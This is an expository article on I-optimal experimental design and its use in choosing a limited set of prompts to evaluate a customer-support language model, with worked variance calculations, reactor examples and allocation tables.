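# I-Optimal Design for Choosing AI Evaluation Prompts

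## Predicting a model's behaviour from a limited set of prompts

I-optimal design is a statistical method for choosing which experiments to run when the experimenter can afford only a few. The experimenter chooses them so that a formula fitted to their results will predict well, on average, across all the conditions of interest, including untested ones. The method developed through work on industrial processes such as chemical reactors. People who test language models, the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem.

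Suppose a company is about to release a language model as a customer-support assistant. Customers will send it a million requests a year about refunds, lost passwords, parcels delivered to a neighbour, and many rarer problems that no one at the company has anticipated. The company can test only 200 requests before release. Which 200 should it choose, and how much can it learn from the results about the other 999,800?

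### Items, scores and what they cost

Each test, called an item, consists of a prompt and a rule for scoring the answer. For example, the prompt might have a customer asking for a refund one day after the 30-day refund window closes, and the rule might award a pass if the assistant declines and explains the policy correctly. The score is often just pass or fail.

A model's score depends on the scoring rule as well as the prompts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a set of 657 office-software tasks, some of them in customer support. A language model's score on each task is the share of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke a guardrail by changing something it had to leave intact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 68.5% under this rule, but it completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the tasks. An evaluator must first decide which of these two measures to predict.

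A benchmark is a standard set of items that evaluators give to many language models. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the 1980s and describes its central idea as follows. If evaluators hold the test conditions constant, differences in the results must come from the systems. Benchmarks vary a lot in size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one with 3,000 questions, each asked once, and another with 66 terminal-based computer tasks, each run three times.

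Running every request as a test would be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a weighted average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, though most of those tasks are long and a support reply costs far less. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard may be a closer guide, because it tests agents (language models that act through software tools) on jobs including customer service. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition. At that price, 200 support requests would cost under $400 and a million would cost about $1.8 million, for one version of one assistant with each request tried once.

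Someone also has to grade the answers. The grader is often another language model, so each graded answer requires further paid calls, as Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* explains. Expert labour costs more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates, with only low-to-medium confidence, that writing and checking GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, cost $500,000 or more, or roughly $430 a task. 林 (2026), in *導入生成式AI別只看算力成本 評估模型耗費人力才是預算大頭*, describes a comparison of language models at the non-profit Girl Effect that used $80 of model fees and 28 person-months of staff time. Choosing items well reduces the costs that grow with each item, but not the months a team spends deciding what a good answer is.

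One argument against choosing prompts carefully is that testing is getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A company whose assistant runs on last year's technology may soon be able to afford to test a hundred thousand requests, and then the choice of items matters much less, at least where a machine can do the marking. Evaluators of the newest systems don't benefit from these falling prices. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, because the price drops only after the capability has arrived.

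### Factors, runs and a fitted surface

The statistics are easier to understand with a factory example. An engineer has a reactor whose yield, the percentage of raw material that ends up as product, depends on two factors, temperature and pressure. The temperature can range from 150 to 190 °C and the pressure from 2 to 6 bar. A run is one batch made at one combination of temperature and pressure, and it takes a day.

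The engineer makes nine batches, at low, middle and high values of each factor, and fits a formula to the nine yields. The formula adds a constant to multiples of temperature, pressure, their squares and their product. Regression estimates the six coefficients from the nine results, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the measured yields. A plot of the formula against temperature and pressure is a curved sheet called a response surface. The engineer can use it to predict the yield at 175 °C and 3 bar without making a batch there.

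That prediction can be wrong because of variance or bias. Two batches at identical settings might yield 71% and 73%, because raw materials and gauges vary slightly. If the engineer repeated the whole nine-run experiment, the coefficients would therefore shift a little, and so would the prediction. Variance measures how widely the predictions would scatter over many such repeats. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging those predictions, because the formula has the wrong shape for the reactor. Repeating the same nine runs reduces the variance but not the bias.

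The variance of a prediction depends heavily on where the runs are placed. For example, if we ignore pressure and assume that yield changes with temperature in a straight line, the engineer could split four runs evenly between 150 °C and 190 °C, or between 160 °C and 180 °C. Both plans take four days, but the variance of the prediction at 190 °C is two and a half times as large under the second, because small errors in the measured yields tilt the fitted line more when the temperatures are closer together. For a formula of this kind, the ratio depends only on the settings and not on the yields, so the engineer can calculate it and optimise the design before making a single batch.

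Suppose the true relationship is not a straight line, and the yield is 60% at both ends of the temperature range and peaks at 75% in the middle, at 170 °C. The first plan, which was better under the straight-line assumption, now produces a flat line at 60%. Its variance is still low everywhere, but its prediction at 170 °C is 15 points too low. All four of its runs are at the ends of the range, so they cannot show the curve.

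Chemical engineers once faced a similar problem. Their process had been stuck for years at a saddle point, a setting from which yield rises in some directions and falls in others. Their straight-line formulas showed no slope there, and they couldn't afford the large experiment that a curved formula then seemed to need. The statistician George Box gave them a cheaper design, and the curve they fitted showed how to increase the yield. Box and K. B. Wilson had introduced the general approach in 1951 in "On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions". Statisticians now call it response surface methodology. Experimenters run a sequence of small designed experiments and summarise each with a simple polynomial that they know is an approximation.

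Predicting well over a whole region is an older aim than Box and Wilson's search for the best setting. In 1918 the Danish statistician Kirstine Smith, working with Karl Pearson in London, studied how the placement of observations affects the precision of a fitted polynomial's predictions. Jack Kiefer and others later built a general theory of optimal designs, with a letter for each criterion. A D-optimal design estimates the coefficients, taken together, as precisely as possible. Two other criteria concern predictions directly. G-optimality minimises the largest prediction variance in the region, and I-optimality (the I is for "integrated") minimises the average. Standard statistical software can now search for such designs once the user supplies a formula and a criterion.

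For the support assistant, a run means giving the language model one request and scoring its reply. The factors are properties of the request, perhaps its topic, length and language. A predictor takes the place of the response surface. It is a statistical model that turns those properties into an expected score. Scores are noisy here too, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different tries. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

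### Three things an evaluator might want to know

Predicting how an assistant will behave can mean answering at least three different questions, and a test set that suits one can be poor for another. Burden and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evaluation: those that describe behaviour as a function of the input, those that report an aggregate, and those that look for extremes. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey by José Hernández-Orallo, also treats average-case and worst-case performance as separate measures.

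The support company might want a prediction for each request, so that it can send the doubtful ones to human staff. This is the reactor problem, and I-optimality is meant for it. The "average" in its definition is taken over the uncertainties of the individual predictions. An I-optimal design makes these small on average over the requests, which is different from estimating the average score precisely.

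Estimating the average score is much easier and needs no predictor. If the company draws 200 requests at random and the assistant passes 90% of them, the true rate is probably within about four percentage points of that, whether customers send ten thousand requests or a million. But a predictor can get the average right without showing which requests will fail, for example by giving every request a 90% chance of success.

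The company might instead fear one particular disaster, such as the assistant giving a customer's address to a stranger. If that happens on one request in 10,000, the year's million requests will include about 100 cases, but 200 random tests have only about a 2% chance of finding one. A good average does not rule out such failures. Neither does G-optimality, which minimizes the largest prediction variance, because the request with the most uncertain prediction may not be the one with the worst outcome. The assistant can fail badly on a request where a pass was predicted with little uncertainty.

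### New prompts, or a new language model

Language models' scores on evaluation items form a table with a row for every model and a column for every item. Evaluators fill in missing scores in two different ways, and both are called "predicting performance".

One approach predicts a language model's scores on new prompts from its scores on other prompts and a description of the prompts themselves. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) does this for a task in which language models sort software requirements into two classes. It systematically varies linguistic properties of the prompts, measures how often the answers are correct, and models the relationship. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) is closer to an industrial experiment. It treats the wording of a prompt as a set of experimental factors, including verbosity and how specific a persona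 the prompt assigns, and compares designs under the same budget of responses from a DeepSeek language model. Each response is a mathematical proof marked out of six, minus one point for every thousand tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text).

In both experiments the researchers control the factors, as the engineer controls a valve. The support company cannot do this because its customers write the requests, so someone has to decide which properties of those requests to measure.

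The other way is to use the scores of older language models on the same items. Those scores show which items are hard and which ones models tend to get right or wrong together, so evaluators can predict much of a new model's performance from a few of its answers. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) collected the results of 65 language models on 109,564 items. The paper's method used a model's answers to 16 items to predict its scores on 112 held-out tasks, with a mean absolute error below 7%. An earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, estimated scores on the 14,000-question multiple-choice exam MMLU from 100 questions, with about 2% error.

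Those numbers are impressive, but they don't guarantee similar results for the support assistant. They concern scores on whole tasks or exams, where errors on single questions can cancel out. They also depend on older language models' answers to the same items, and no such answers exist for next year's customer requests. Krumdick and colleagues also choose each item based on the answers so far, whereas a classical I-optimal design fixes the whole list before any answers come in. A fixed list is simpler to run and gives every language model the same test, but it can't be adjusted if an answer is unexpected.

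The company has a log of real requests to pick from and money for 200 tests. It could draw the requests at random, which requires no theory and gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate. Or it could describe every request in the log by a set of numbers, assume a formula that links those numbers to success, and have a computer choose the 200 requests that leave the least average uncertainty about the rest. The second method takes more work, so it needs to predict the assistant's behaviour on untested requests enough better than the first to justify it. The reactor example depended on having two smooth factors and a formula of roughly the right shape. Those conditions may not hold here, because a customer's request is a piece of text and the result is often just a pass or fail.

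## How a design minimises average prediction variance

As in the reactor example, the variance of a prediction does not depend on the results, so an evaluator can calculate it for any list of planned runs. The evaluator also needs to specify the features the predictor uses and the inputs for which predictions must be good.

### From a list of runs to an average variance

Suppose that p numbers describe each input x. Together they form its feature vector f(x). The predictor multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the products:

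f(x)'β = f₁(x)β₁ + f₂(x)β₂ + … + fₚ(x)βₚ

Here β is the column of coefficients, and the prime turns the column f(x) into a row, so their product is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. The feature vector is (1, x) for a straight line in one factor and (1, x, x²) for a quadratic curve. Statisticians call both predictors linear because the coefficients enter only as multipliers.

A run at x gives f(x)'β plus a random error. The standard theory assumes that the errors average zero, have the same variance σ² everywhere and are unrelated from one run to the next. Now stack the feature vectors of the n runs as the rows of a matrix X, and put the n results in a column Y. Least squares estimates the coefficients as

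β̂ = (X'X)⁻¹X'Y

The p-by-p information matrix X'X is the sum of f(x)f(x)' over all the runs. Inverting it is the matrix version of dividing by the amount of information, so more information means less uncertainty.

Since β̂ is a fixed matrix times the results, the errors in Y pass straight through that matrix. Carrying their variance through gives the covariance matrix of the coefficients:

Cov(β̂) = (X'X)⁻¹X' · σ²I · X(X'X)⁻¹ = σ²(X'X)⁻¹

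(The I in the middle is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.) The diagonal of the result holds the variance of each coefficient, and the other entries describe how the errors in different coefficients move together. A prediction at x adds up the estimated coefficients with the weights f(x), so its variance is

Var(ŷ(x)) = σ² f(x)'(X'X)⁻¹f(x)

We can check this with the reactor engineer's two four-run plans for a straight line, coding 150 °C as −1 and 190 °C as 1. With two runs at each end, the information matrix has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the prediction variance at 190 °C is σ²(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5σ². With two runs each at 160 and 180 °C, coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the diagonal is 4 and 1, and the variance at 190 °C is σ²(1/4 + 1) = 1.25σ², which is two and a half times as large, as stated earlier.

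The remaining step is the average. The target distribution specifies how much each input counts. If we multiply out f(x)'(X'X)⁻¹f(x), every term is an entry of (X'X)⁻¹ times a product of two features, and only the products change with x. To average the variance we therefore need only the average of each product. The moment matrix B, the average of f(x)f(x)' over the target distribution, holds exactly those numbers. The result is

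average prediction variance = σ² tr[(X'X)⁻¹B]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. De Oliveira, de Oliveira and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction properties of optimum response surface designs*, derive this for a region where every setting counts equally, and Karl (2026), in *Factoring A-Optimality into D-Optimality and Sphericity*, allows any weights.

Weights matter for the support company because its customers ask about some things far more than others. It can take its log of past requests as the target distribution and average f(x)f(x)' over the log to get B. With 20 features, B is a 20-by-20 matrix however long the log is, and the company computes it once. The noise variance σ² multiplies every design's average prediction variance by the same amount, so the company can rank designs without knowing σ².

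Goos, Jones and Syafitri, in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments*, list I-, V-, IV- and Q-optimality as names for this criterion. Welch (1984), in *Computer-Aided Design of Experiments for Response Estimation*, took the name V-optimality from a 1959 paper by Box and Draper and equated it with Valerii Fedorov's Q-optimality. Some writers use V for an average over a list of specific points, which is how Welch computed it, and I for an average over a continuous region. Under that usage, choosing prompts to make predictions for a log of requests would be a V-optimality problem. Both versions use the same formula with a different B.

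### A curve over one temperature range

Suppose the engineer now ignores pressure and suspects that yield follows a curve in temperature. The feature vector is (1, x, x²), with x running from −1 (150 °C) through 0 (170 °C) to 1 (190 °C), and every temperature in the range counts equally. First consider only designs that place runs at −1, 0 and 1, with a share m in the middle and a share w at each end, so that m + 2w = 1.

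A curve with three coefficients can pass exactly through three points, so the least-squares curve passes through the average result at each of the three settings. Call these averages ȳ₋₁, ȳ₀ and ȳ₁. The prediction at any other temperature is then a weighted sum of them:

ŷ(x) = ½x(x − 1)·ȳ₋₁ + (1 − x²)·ȳ₀ + ½x(x + 1)·ȳ₁

At x = 0 the weights are 0, 1 and 0, as they should be. The middle average comes from nm runs and has variance σ²/(nm), while each end average has variance σ²/(nw). Squaring the weights and adding up gives

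Var(ŷ(x)) = (σ²/n) · [(1 − x²)²/m + x²(1 + x²)/(2w)]

Over the interval x² averages 1/3 and x⁴ averages 1/5. So (1 − x²)² averages 8/15 and x²(1 + x²)/2 averages 4/15, and the average prediction variance is

(σ²/n) · [8/(15m) + 4/(15w)]

The two ends together get 1 − m of the runs, so w = (1 − m)/2, and the bracket simplifies to 8/(15m(1 − m)). This is smallest when m(1 − m) is largest, at m = 1/2. The I-optimal design therefore puts half the runs in the middle and a quarter at each end, and its average variance is 32/15, or about 2.13, in units of σ²/n. An engineer with four days would make one batch at 150 °C, two at 170 °C and one at 190 °C. Goos and colleagues report the same weights and average variance for mixtures of two ingredients, where the proportion of one ingredient replaces temperature.

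Under this design the variance is 2 in the middle of the range, falls to 1.75 at 160 and 180 °C, and rises to 4 at the two ends. The ends get few runs because predictions there make up only a small part of the average.

### Other aims and other weights

A D-optimal design (D for determinant) maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region in which the true coefficients plausibly lie. For the three-setting designs this determinant is proportional to m(1 − m)², which is largest at m = 1/3, so the engineer would split the runs equally. The average prediction variance is then 2.40, about 12% more than under the I-optimal design. The I-optimal design predicts better over two-thirds of the range, from about 157 to 183 °C, and worse over the rest.

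The G-optimal design has the smallest possible maximum variance. The variance is 1/m at the middle setting and 1/w at each end. Three shares that add up to one cannot all exceed a third, so at least one of these variances is 3 or more. Equal shares make all three variances exactly 3, and the variance between the settings is lower, so equal shares are G-optimal. This is also the D-optimal design, for a reason the next part explains. However, Goos and colleagues cite work finding that a lower maximum often requires larger variances over most of the region, and they prefer I-optimality for this reason.

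A-optimality minimises the average variance of the coefficients, or equivalently the trace of (X'X)⁻¹. This is the I-criterion with the moment matrix replaced by the identity matrix. In the temperature example, the A-optimal weights are also 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Wong (2011), in *Comparing robust properties of A, D, E and G-optimal designs*, reports that this design has an efficiency of 0.75 for minimising the maximum prediction variance, which matches the ratio of 3 to 4 found above. For polynomials of degree eight, the A-optimal design's efficiency on this criterion falls to 0.423.

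The agreement between A and I depends on the units. If the engineer records temperature as degrees above or below 170 °C, instead of on the scale from −1 to 1, the slope per degree is 20 times smaller and its variance 400 times smaller. The variance of the constant then dominates the sum, and the A-optimal design puts about 95% of the runs at 170 °C. The I-optimal design does not change, because the predictions are the same curve in any units. Karl proves in general that a change of coding can reorder designs under A but not under I. An evaluator can therefore measure a prompt's length in words or in hundreds of words without changing which design is I-optimal.

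Sometimes only one number is of interest. A c-optimal design minimises the variance of a single combination of the coefficients, c'β̂, where the experimenter picks the weights c. If the engineer cared only about the yield at 190 °C, the best plan would be to make every batch at 190 °C. For the mean yield over the whole range, we average the three weights in the prediction formula, which gives

predicted mean = ȳ₋₁/6 + 2ȳ₀/3 + ȳ₁/6

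This is Simpson's rule, which approximates the area under a curve from three heights. The variance of the predicted mean is (σ²/n) · [4/(9m) + 1/(18w)], where m is the share of runs at the middle point and w is the share at each end. It is smallest when the shares match the weights, at 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

All variances below are in units of σ²/n. The last row describes a large number of runs at temperatures drawn uniformly at random.

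| Design | Shares at −1, 0, 1 | Average variance | Largest variance | Variance of predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-optimal | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2.13 | 4 | 1.11 |
| D-optimal (and G-optimal) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.40 | 3 | 1.50 |
| c-optimal for the mean | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 2.40 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Uniform random sampling | whole range | 3.00 | 9 | 1.00 |

Random sampling is the worst of the four for predicting at individual temperatures and ties for the best on the mean. The contrast is greater for a plan with half the runs at x = −0.577 and half at x = 0.577, or about 158 and 182 °C. Over those runs x averages 0 and x² averages 1/3, as they do over the whole range, so the plain average of the results estimates the mean yield with variance 1.00, which is as good as any plan can do. But runs at two temperatures can't determine the curve's three coefficients, so the plan is useless for predicting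 yields at individual temperatures.

### Checking that no better design exists

The calculation above considered only three settings, so a design with five settings, or with runs spread across the range, might do better. The equivalence theorem can settle whether one does, but it applies to idealised designs.

An exact design is a list of n runs that can be carried out. A continuous design specifies only the share of runs at each point, such as 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and these shares need not give whole numbers of runs. With ten runs, the engineer cannot make 2.5 batches at each end. Making 3, 5 and 2 batches gives a scaled average variance of 2.18, about 2% above the ideal. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, note that the loss from rounding a D-optimal continuous design shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Continuous designs are also much easier to analyse, because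 a small change in the shares produces a small change in the variance.

Let M = X'X/n be the information matrix per run, so that the scaled average variance is tr(M⁻¹B). Now suppose the engineer takes a tiny share ε of the runs, drawn evenly from the whole design, and moves it to a single setting x. M becomes (1 − ε)M + εf(x)f(x)', and differentiating shows that the average variance changes by approximately

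ε · [tr(M⁻¹B) − f(x)'M⁻¹BM⁻¹f(x)]

If the design is I-optimal, no such move can lower the average, so the bracket cannot be negative. In other words,

f(x)'M⁻¹BM⁻¹f(x) ≤ tr(M⁻¹B) for every x in the region

The left side measures how much an extra run at x would help, and the two sides are equal at the settings the design already uses. The condition is also sufficient, so any design that meets it minimises the average variance. This is because the average variance is a convex function of M, so any local minimum is also a global one. Any other design is a mixture of single settings, so if no small move towards a single setting reduces the average variance, no larger change does either.

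For the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the left side equals 32/15 − (28/15)x²(1 − x²). The subtracted term is zero at −1, 0 and 1, and positive everywhere else between −1 and 1. The design therefore passes the test, which means that no continuous design with any number of settings has a lower average variance.

Goos and colleagues used this test to find an error in a 1995 paper by Liu and Neudecker, which gave 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 as the I-optimal weights for the two-ingredient problem. That design's average variance is 2.22. At the middle setting, the left side of the condition is 3.33, which exceeds 2.22, so moving some runs to the middle would improve the design.

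In the original theorem, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a continuous design is D-optimal exactly when f(x)'M⁻¹f(x) ≤ p throughout the region, where p is the number of coefficients. The left side is the scaled prediction variance, so its maximum under a D-optimal design is p. No design can have a lower maximum, because the variance averaged over a design's own runs is always tr(M⁻¹M) = p, and the maximum cannot be less than the average. The D- and G-optimal designs therefore coincide. *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality* (Sagnol, 2014) gives a short proof along the same lines. In *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* (1974), Kiefer extended the method to a wide family of criteria.

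The guarantee does not fully hold for exact designs. Welch points out that when n is not much larger than p, the exact D- and G-optimal designs can differ. Goos and colleagues give an example with three ingredients, six coefficients and seven runs, in which six exact designs tie for D-optimality. Three of them repeat a pure ingredient and have an average prediction variance of 0.619σ², while the other three repeat a two-way blend and have 0.547σ². The I-optimal design has 0.495σ². Someone who asked software for a D-optimal design could get either kind, with no warning that the first kind predicts noticeably worse. Search algorithms are used to find good exact designs.

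### A comparison with five factors

The gap between I- and D-optimality in the temperature example is modest, but it can be much larger with more factors. Karl compared I-, D- and A-optimal designs, each with 26 runs and five factors. The predictor had 21 coefficients: a constant, five straight-line terms, five squares and ten products of pairs. The target distribution was uniform over the five-dimensional cube. The I-optimal design's average prediction variance was about 35.4% lower than the D-optimal design's, while the D-optimal design was only 4.8% better on the D-optimality scale. The A-optimal design's average variance was about 1.7% higher than the I-optimal design's.

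If variance were inversely proportional to the number of runs, the engineer would need about 40 runs with a D-optimal design to match 26 with an I-optimal one. At one batch a day, that would take two more weeks.

A two-factor example from the documentation of JMP, a commercial statistics package, shows where the difference comes from. The I-optimal design places four runs at the centre of the region, and the D-optimal design places one. The prediction variance at the centre is 0.208σ² for the I-optimal design and 0.536σ² for the D-optimal design, and the medians over the region are about 0.27σ² and 0.4σ². The D-optimal design usually predicts better in the corners, but they take up little of the region. JMP switches its recommended criterion from D to I when a user adds squared terms to the predictor.

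This asymmetry is common, and Jones and Goos use it to argue that I-optimality should be the usual choice for response surfaces, where the main purpose is prediction. De Oliveira and colleagues compare designs for a bread recipe experiment with three factors, 26 runs and ten coefficients. Their I-optimal design is 91% efficient by the D-criterion for estimating the coefficients other than the constant, whereas the design that is best for those coefficients is only 76% efficient for prediction.

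They also point out a weakness of I-optimality, which is that it treats σ² as known when a real experimenter has to estimate it. The safest way to estimate it is to repeat runs at the same settings, because differences between those runs cannot come from the fitted formula having the wrong shape. The I-optimal bread design repeats few settings and leaves only five independent comparisons for estimating the noise. De Oliveira and colleagues found another design with twelve such comparisons and an average variance only about 3% higher. Its confidence intervals would be narrower on average, since a less precise estimate of the noise requires wider intervals. An evaluator who gives a language model each prompt only once has a similar problem, because they cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the scatter is noise.

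### What random sampling already achieves

The natural rival to any chosen design is a random sample, and the same formula shows how well it does. Suppose the evaluator draws n runs at random from the target distribution. The information matrix X'X is a sum of n independent copies of f(x)f(x)', and the average of each copy is B. For large n, then, X'X is close to nB, and

average prediction variance ≈ σ² tr[(nB)⁻¹B] = σ² tr(identity matrix)/n = σ²p/n

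Each coefficient adds σ²/n to the average prediction variance, regardless of which feature it multiplies or how the inputs are distributed. With 200 random requests and 20 features, the support company would get an average variance of about 0.1σ².

The approximation σ²p/n underestimates the average variance, because the inverse of a random matrix is larger on average than the inverse of its average. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that when the predictor has the right form, the average variance under random sampling is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) for every distribution of features. For normally distributed features, the average variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1). With 20 features and 200 requests, the lower bound is 0.11σ², close to the approximation of 0.1σ². With 100 features and 200 requests, it is 0.99σ², nearly twice the 0.5σ² from the approximation.

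Rare features cause a worse problem. Suppose one feature marks requests written in Welsh, which make up 1% of all requests. A random sample of 200 will contain no Welsh requests about 13% of the time, making it impossible to estimate the Welsh coefficient from the data. Mourtada shows that when a random sample can miss a feature in this way, the expected error is infinite if the coefficients can take any value. In practice the company would drop the feature or assume that its effect is small. A chosen test set avoids the problem by deliberately including a few Welsh requests.

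If the evaluator may run any input that counts towards the average, the target distribution is itself a possible continuous design, so an I-optimal continuous design never has an average variance above σ²p/n, or p when scaled by n/σ². In the temperature example, the scaled average variance is 2.13 instead of 3, a reduction of 29%. The advantage may grow quickly with the number of factors, judging by the mixture results of Goos and colleagues. For three ingredients and six coefficients, their I-optimal design has a scaled average variance of 3.24, against 6 for uniform random sampling. For six ingredients and 21 coefficients, the figures are 6.30 and 21, so random sampling would need more than three times as many runs to match the I-optimal design.

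Much of that gain comes from extreme settings, namely pure ingredients and exact half-and-half blends, which a uniform random draw almost never produces. A chemist can mix these on demand, but an evaluator working from a log of requests can pick only what customers have written. All of these figures also assume that the predictor has the right form, because the criterion does not include bias.

Choosing the runs does almost nothing to improve the estimate of the overall mean. Suppose the predictor has a constant term. Least squares estimates the mean over the target distribution as a weighted sum of the results, c₁Y₁ + c₂Y₂ + … + cₙYₙ, where the weights depend on the design. If the true response were 70% everywhere and there were no noise, the estimated mean would also be 70%, so the weights must add up to 1. When the errors have equal variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ²(c₁² +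 c₂² + … + cₙ²). Because the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares is smallest when each weight is 1/n, and then it equals 1/n. So no design can bring the variance of the predicted mean below σ²/n.

Random sampling with regression already reaches this floor to first order. *Semi-supervised Inference* (Zhang, Brown and Cai, 2016) studies an estimate made by fitting a regression to a random sample and correcting the sample average for any difference between the sample's average features and the known population averages. The estimate's variance is approximately τ²/n, where τ² is the variance left over after the best linear fit. If the predictor has the right form and the errors have equal variance, τ² equals σ² and the variance matches the floor. The result holds for large samples even if the true relationship is not linear, though τ² then includes the misfit.

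The plain sample average has a higher variance than the regression estimate because it also includes the variation that the features explain. In the earlier example, suppose yield follows a parabola, from 75% in the middle of the temperature range to 60% at the ends, and batch noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Noise then contributes a variance of 1 squared point, and differences in temperature add 20. The plain average of n random batches therefore has variance 21/n, while the regression estimate has about 1/n. For a support assistant, the gain would be much smaller if the features explained little of the difference between passes and fails. The correction takes little work, however, because the company can calculate the average features from its log without running any tests.

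The same trade-off appears when the inputs fall into categories. Suppose 80% of support requests concern orders, 15% refunds and 5% account security, and the predictor is a separate success rate for each topic, with equal noise in all three. If topic k makes up a share qₖ of requests and gets a share wₖ of the tests, the scaled average prediction variance is the sum of qₖ/wₖ. Proportional sampling makes each ratio 1 and the total 3, which is p again. The sum is smallest, at 2.27, when each wₖ is proportional to the square root of qₖ. Out of 200 tests, orders would then get 119 instead of 160, refunds 51 instead of 30, and account security 30 instead of 10. If all three topics were equally common, the square-root rule would give each a third of the tests, the same as proportional sampling.

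To estimate the overall success rate from the 119, 51 and 30 tests, the company would weight each topic's result by its share of requests. The variance of that estimate would be about 18% higher than with 160, 30 and 10 tests, but the company would know much more precisely how well the assistant handles account security.

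## Stating prompt selection as a design problem

The support company can use its log of past requests as the target distribution. An engineer whose region of interest is a rectangle of temperatures and pressures can count every point in it equally, but this doesn't work for prompts because most strings of characters are gibberish, and nobody cares how a support assistant handles them.

### A log instead of a region

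The moment matrix B depends only on features, so the company can estimate it from logged requests without scoring them. Shoham and Avron (2020), in *Experimental Design for Overparameterized Learning*, note that a sample of inputs is enough to estimate B when the input distribution is unknown. With 50,000 old requests, the sampling error is small. A feature that marks 1% of requests would appear about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 22. If a language model has to rate every request to compute the features, the company might use only 5,000 requests to reduce the cost.

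Yu, Bi and Tresp (2006), in *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design*, used such a list of unscored inputs in a method that picks the runs that minimise the average prediction variance over the list. In one test, the inputs formed four clusters in a plane and only four runs were allowed. Their method chose points that represented the whole set, while an A-optimal design, which is meant to estimate coefficients precisely, chose points on the outer border, where there was little to predict.

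Yu and colleagues use one list as both the target and the candidate pool, but the two can differ. The support company wants predictions for every kind of request, but it may only be able to test requests that contain no personal data and that staff can write a scoring rule for. It can then compute B from the full log and choose the runs from the smaller pool. It can also give a request extra weight in B if a wrong prediction about it would be expensive.

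### Prompts sorted into categories

The simplest feature is a category. Suppose category k makes up a share qₖ of requests, gets nₖ tests, and has scores with standard deviation sₖ. The predictor gives every request the average score of the tests in its category, and the variance of that average is sₖ²/nₖ. The average prediction variance is therefore

q₁s₁²/n₁ + q₂s₂²/n₂ + … + q_K s_K²/n_K

One more test in category k lowers this sum by about qₖsₖ²/nₖ². At the best allocation, this reduction is equal across categories, since otherwise the company could lower the sum by moving a test to a category with a larger reduction. So nₖ must be proportional to sₖ√qₖ.

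In the overall mean score, each category's average has weight qₖ, so its variance has weight qₖ². The same argument makes nₖ proportional to sₖqₖ. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (2021) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which concerns human auditing of AI answers, derives Neyman allocation and proportional allocation from one general problem. Proportional allocation minimises an error bound that doesn't require knowing the standard deviations. Neyman allocation can do better when the standard deviations differ a lot, but it requires estimating them first.

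When the standard deviations are equal, the I-optimal allocation is the square-root rule from the earlier example. If 80% of requests concern orders, 10% refunds and 10% account security, 100 tests split into about 59, 21 and 21. The average prediction variance is then 0.0233σ², compared with 0.030σ² under proportional allocation. The rounded numbers add up to 101, but removing one order test barely increases the variance. Rounding does not always give the best whole numbers, and *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* mentions an exact algorithm for Neyman allocation.

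Unequal standard deviations can matter more than unequal shares. Suppose graders score replies from 0 to 10, and the scores have standard deviations of 1 for orders, 3 for refunds and 2 for account security.

| Allocation | Orders | Refunds | Security | Average prediction variance | Variance of overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.140 | 0.0210 |
| Equal | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 0.063 | 0.0231 |
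| I-optimal | 36 | 38 | 26 | 0.061 | 0.0217 |
| Neyman | 62 | 23 | 15 | 0.079 | 0.0169 |

Proportional allocation is by far the worst for predicting individual requests. The equal split does almost as well as the I-optimal one, but only because the rare topics have noisier scores in this example. The company would have to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot or from its previous assistant's scores. If five refund requests in a pilot all scored 9, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the formula would allocate no further tests to refunds. Setting a minimum number of tests per category prevents this.

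National statistics offices face the same conflict when one survey has to produce estimates for both the regions and the whole country. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, compared allocations of 10,000 interviews across the 26 Swiss cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. They weighted each canton's error by its population raised to a chosen power, where a power of 1 corresponds to the I-criterion. With that weighting and no priority for the national average, the best allocation had 11% less error than proportional allocation and 21% less than an equal split. When they gave the national average a high priority, proportional allocation was close to the best.

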